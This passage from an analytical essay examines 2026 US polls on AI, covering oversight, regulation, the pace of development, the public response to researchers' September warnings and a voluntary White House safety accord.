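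The wording of all three questions implies that more safety means less progress, contrary to balanced optimism. A respondent who thinks the country can have both must still pick one. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC avoided this problem by asking people to rate each goal separately. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. At least roughly 3 in 10 must therefore have rated both goals that highly. The lopsided results of the forced-choice questions show which goal people would give up first, but they are much weaker evidence of how many want to give one up.

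### How much oversight people want

Support for oversight varies less with question wording than concern does. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Because the question mentioned a drawback, this figure is more informative than the 91 percent who said that guardrails of some kind were important. However, respondents gave up nothing by answering, and the question did not mention other drawbacks, such as more expensive products or delayed medicines.

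Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Among frequent users, 62 percent wanted more, as did 57 percent of those who said they loved the technology. Annenberg found a similarly narrow gap in the summer, when 63 percent of heavy users and 71 percent of non-users said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who like AI are thus slightly less likely to support more regulation, but most of them still do. A message that made people like AI more would therefore not necessarily end majority support for oversight.

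People also want AI companies to move more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The overall figure falls between those from two earlier polls, 59 percent in a Fox News poll in January and 71 percent in a YouGov (2026) poll in May, so there is little sign that the warnings produced it.

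Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Much of the support for a pause may come from people who would settle for something milder, and those are the people a hopeful message could most easily win over without making them oppose regulation.

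### The September warnings as a natural test

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development, while President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed reports of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

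Researchers can compare opinion before and after a sudden, widely reported warning. This comparison tests the effect of a warning, not of an even-handed or hopeful message. The executives' part of the warning came closer to presenting a danger along with a remedy, since they wanted time for regulation to catch up.

The table lists questions that pollsters asked both before and after. The last two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

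| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 |
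| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

The 39 percent was a new high, as Reuters reported, but the series began only in March. The poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll's was similar, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 4 points. Annenberg's panel, which surveyed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July, before the warnings, shows roughly how much opinion drifts in an ordinary season. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly fell by 2.4 points, and the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5, but neither change was statistically clear. The 3-point rise in September is only slightly larger than those changes.

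The flat results don't prove that the warnings failed. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society now, and Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life. Someone who has started to fear that AI will kill everyone in 2035 has no particular reason to change their answer to either question. YouGov did ask about the danger itself, and its figures moved much more, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll taken on 18–21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both describe growing worry. But a rise since 2023 could have happened at any point in three years, so it can't all be attributed to one week of news.

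YouGov's figures also suggest that Americans are starting to divide over AI along political lines. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about extinction in 2023 but 17 points apart in 2026. In the September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Battiston and colleagues found no partisan divide in responses to their messages in 2024. The theory of cultural cognition would predict a divide once views on AI had become a sign of group membership, and a president who dismisses the warnings could help bring that about. The parties differ less on some other measures. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties favoured keeping AI under human control.

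#### Events and the way people describe them

Even a clear jump in September would not have been caused by framing alone. The public had also learned of OpenAI's hacking incident over the summer, which was new information however journalists presented it, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. To isolate the effect of framing, a researcher would need to compare similar people who learned of the same resignation from reports with and without a reassuring conclusion. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not isolate it, because those who followed the news probably already cared more about AI.

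Readers also interpret a warning according to the motive they see behind it. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, while 26 percent thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

The largest change in Quinnipiac's series came between April 2025 and March 2026, a period with no comparable week of warnings. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Concern about work is therefore a plausible reason for the change, though the poll can't establish it. As in the Hart polls, part of the change came from undecided people, since the share with no opinion on harm and good fell from 18 to 11 percent. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion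 shifts* shows a similar decline on a question about benefits and risks, from about 15–17 percent "not sure" to about 9 percent. As more people settle on a view, a hopeful article reaches fewer readers who haven't yet formed one.

### Where AI ranks, and which danger people mean

Attention to AI changed more than concern about it did. In December 2025, 7 percent of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. The share rose to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tested that year. A ten-point rise in two months is too large to attribute to chance in polls of ordinary size, and its timing fits the warnings.

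AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind health care (41 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and inflation (61 percent). In Jain's poll in May and June, 6 percent of voters named AI, but they could choose only two issues, so the two polls are not evidence of a surge from 6 to 21 percent.

The ranking doesn't show what people had in mind when they chose AI. Some may have meant a loss of control and others their electricity bill. Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, a much larger change than on any other repeated question about AI policy or impact. The rise came before September and suggests that a visible, local issue can change opinion faster than a general argument about the technology.

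When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That 33 percent is a large share for a danger that few news articles about AI's harms mention. But the question didn't measure how much each danger worried respondents, and many of the 52 percent may fear both. Navigator's poll doesn't separate the two dangers, because it combines cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity" into one item on safety and security. That item ranked first, with 44 percent naming it among their top two concerns, but there is no way to tell how many of them were thinking about alignment.

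Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave Ortutay and Sanders an answer that fit no single category. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Research on fear appeals suggests that people who feel unable to control a danger may stop thinking about it without deciding that it is small.

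### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The name refers to AI in general, because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

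The accord gives the public part of what it asked for, because outside auditors provide some independence. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside both government and industry, and 21 percent chose AI companies. But the 86 percent in Quinnipiac's poll supported *requiring* companies to meet safety standards, and the accord is voluntary. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This result agrees with Quinnipiac's, but it deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for such standards and chose the alternatives.

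Public demand alone can't explain the timing of the accord. Eight in ten voters already wanted a careful approach in December 2025, nine months before it was signed. The level of attention changed in those months, which also brought the warnings, the hacking incident, an approaching election and the companies' own calls for oversight. The polls can't show how much each of these influenced the government.

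Signing an accord suggests to people that the dangers are real and that someone has begun to manage them, so it is a form of balanced optimism. If such assurances quickly reduced the demand for rules, Navigator's October poll, taken after the signing, might have shown some decline, but two-thirds of Americans still wanted more regulation. Many of them had probably not heard of the accord, though, and Navigator didn't ask whether they had.
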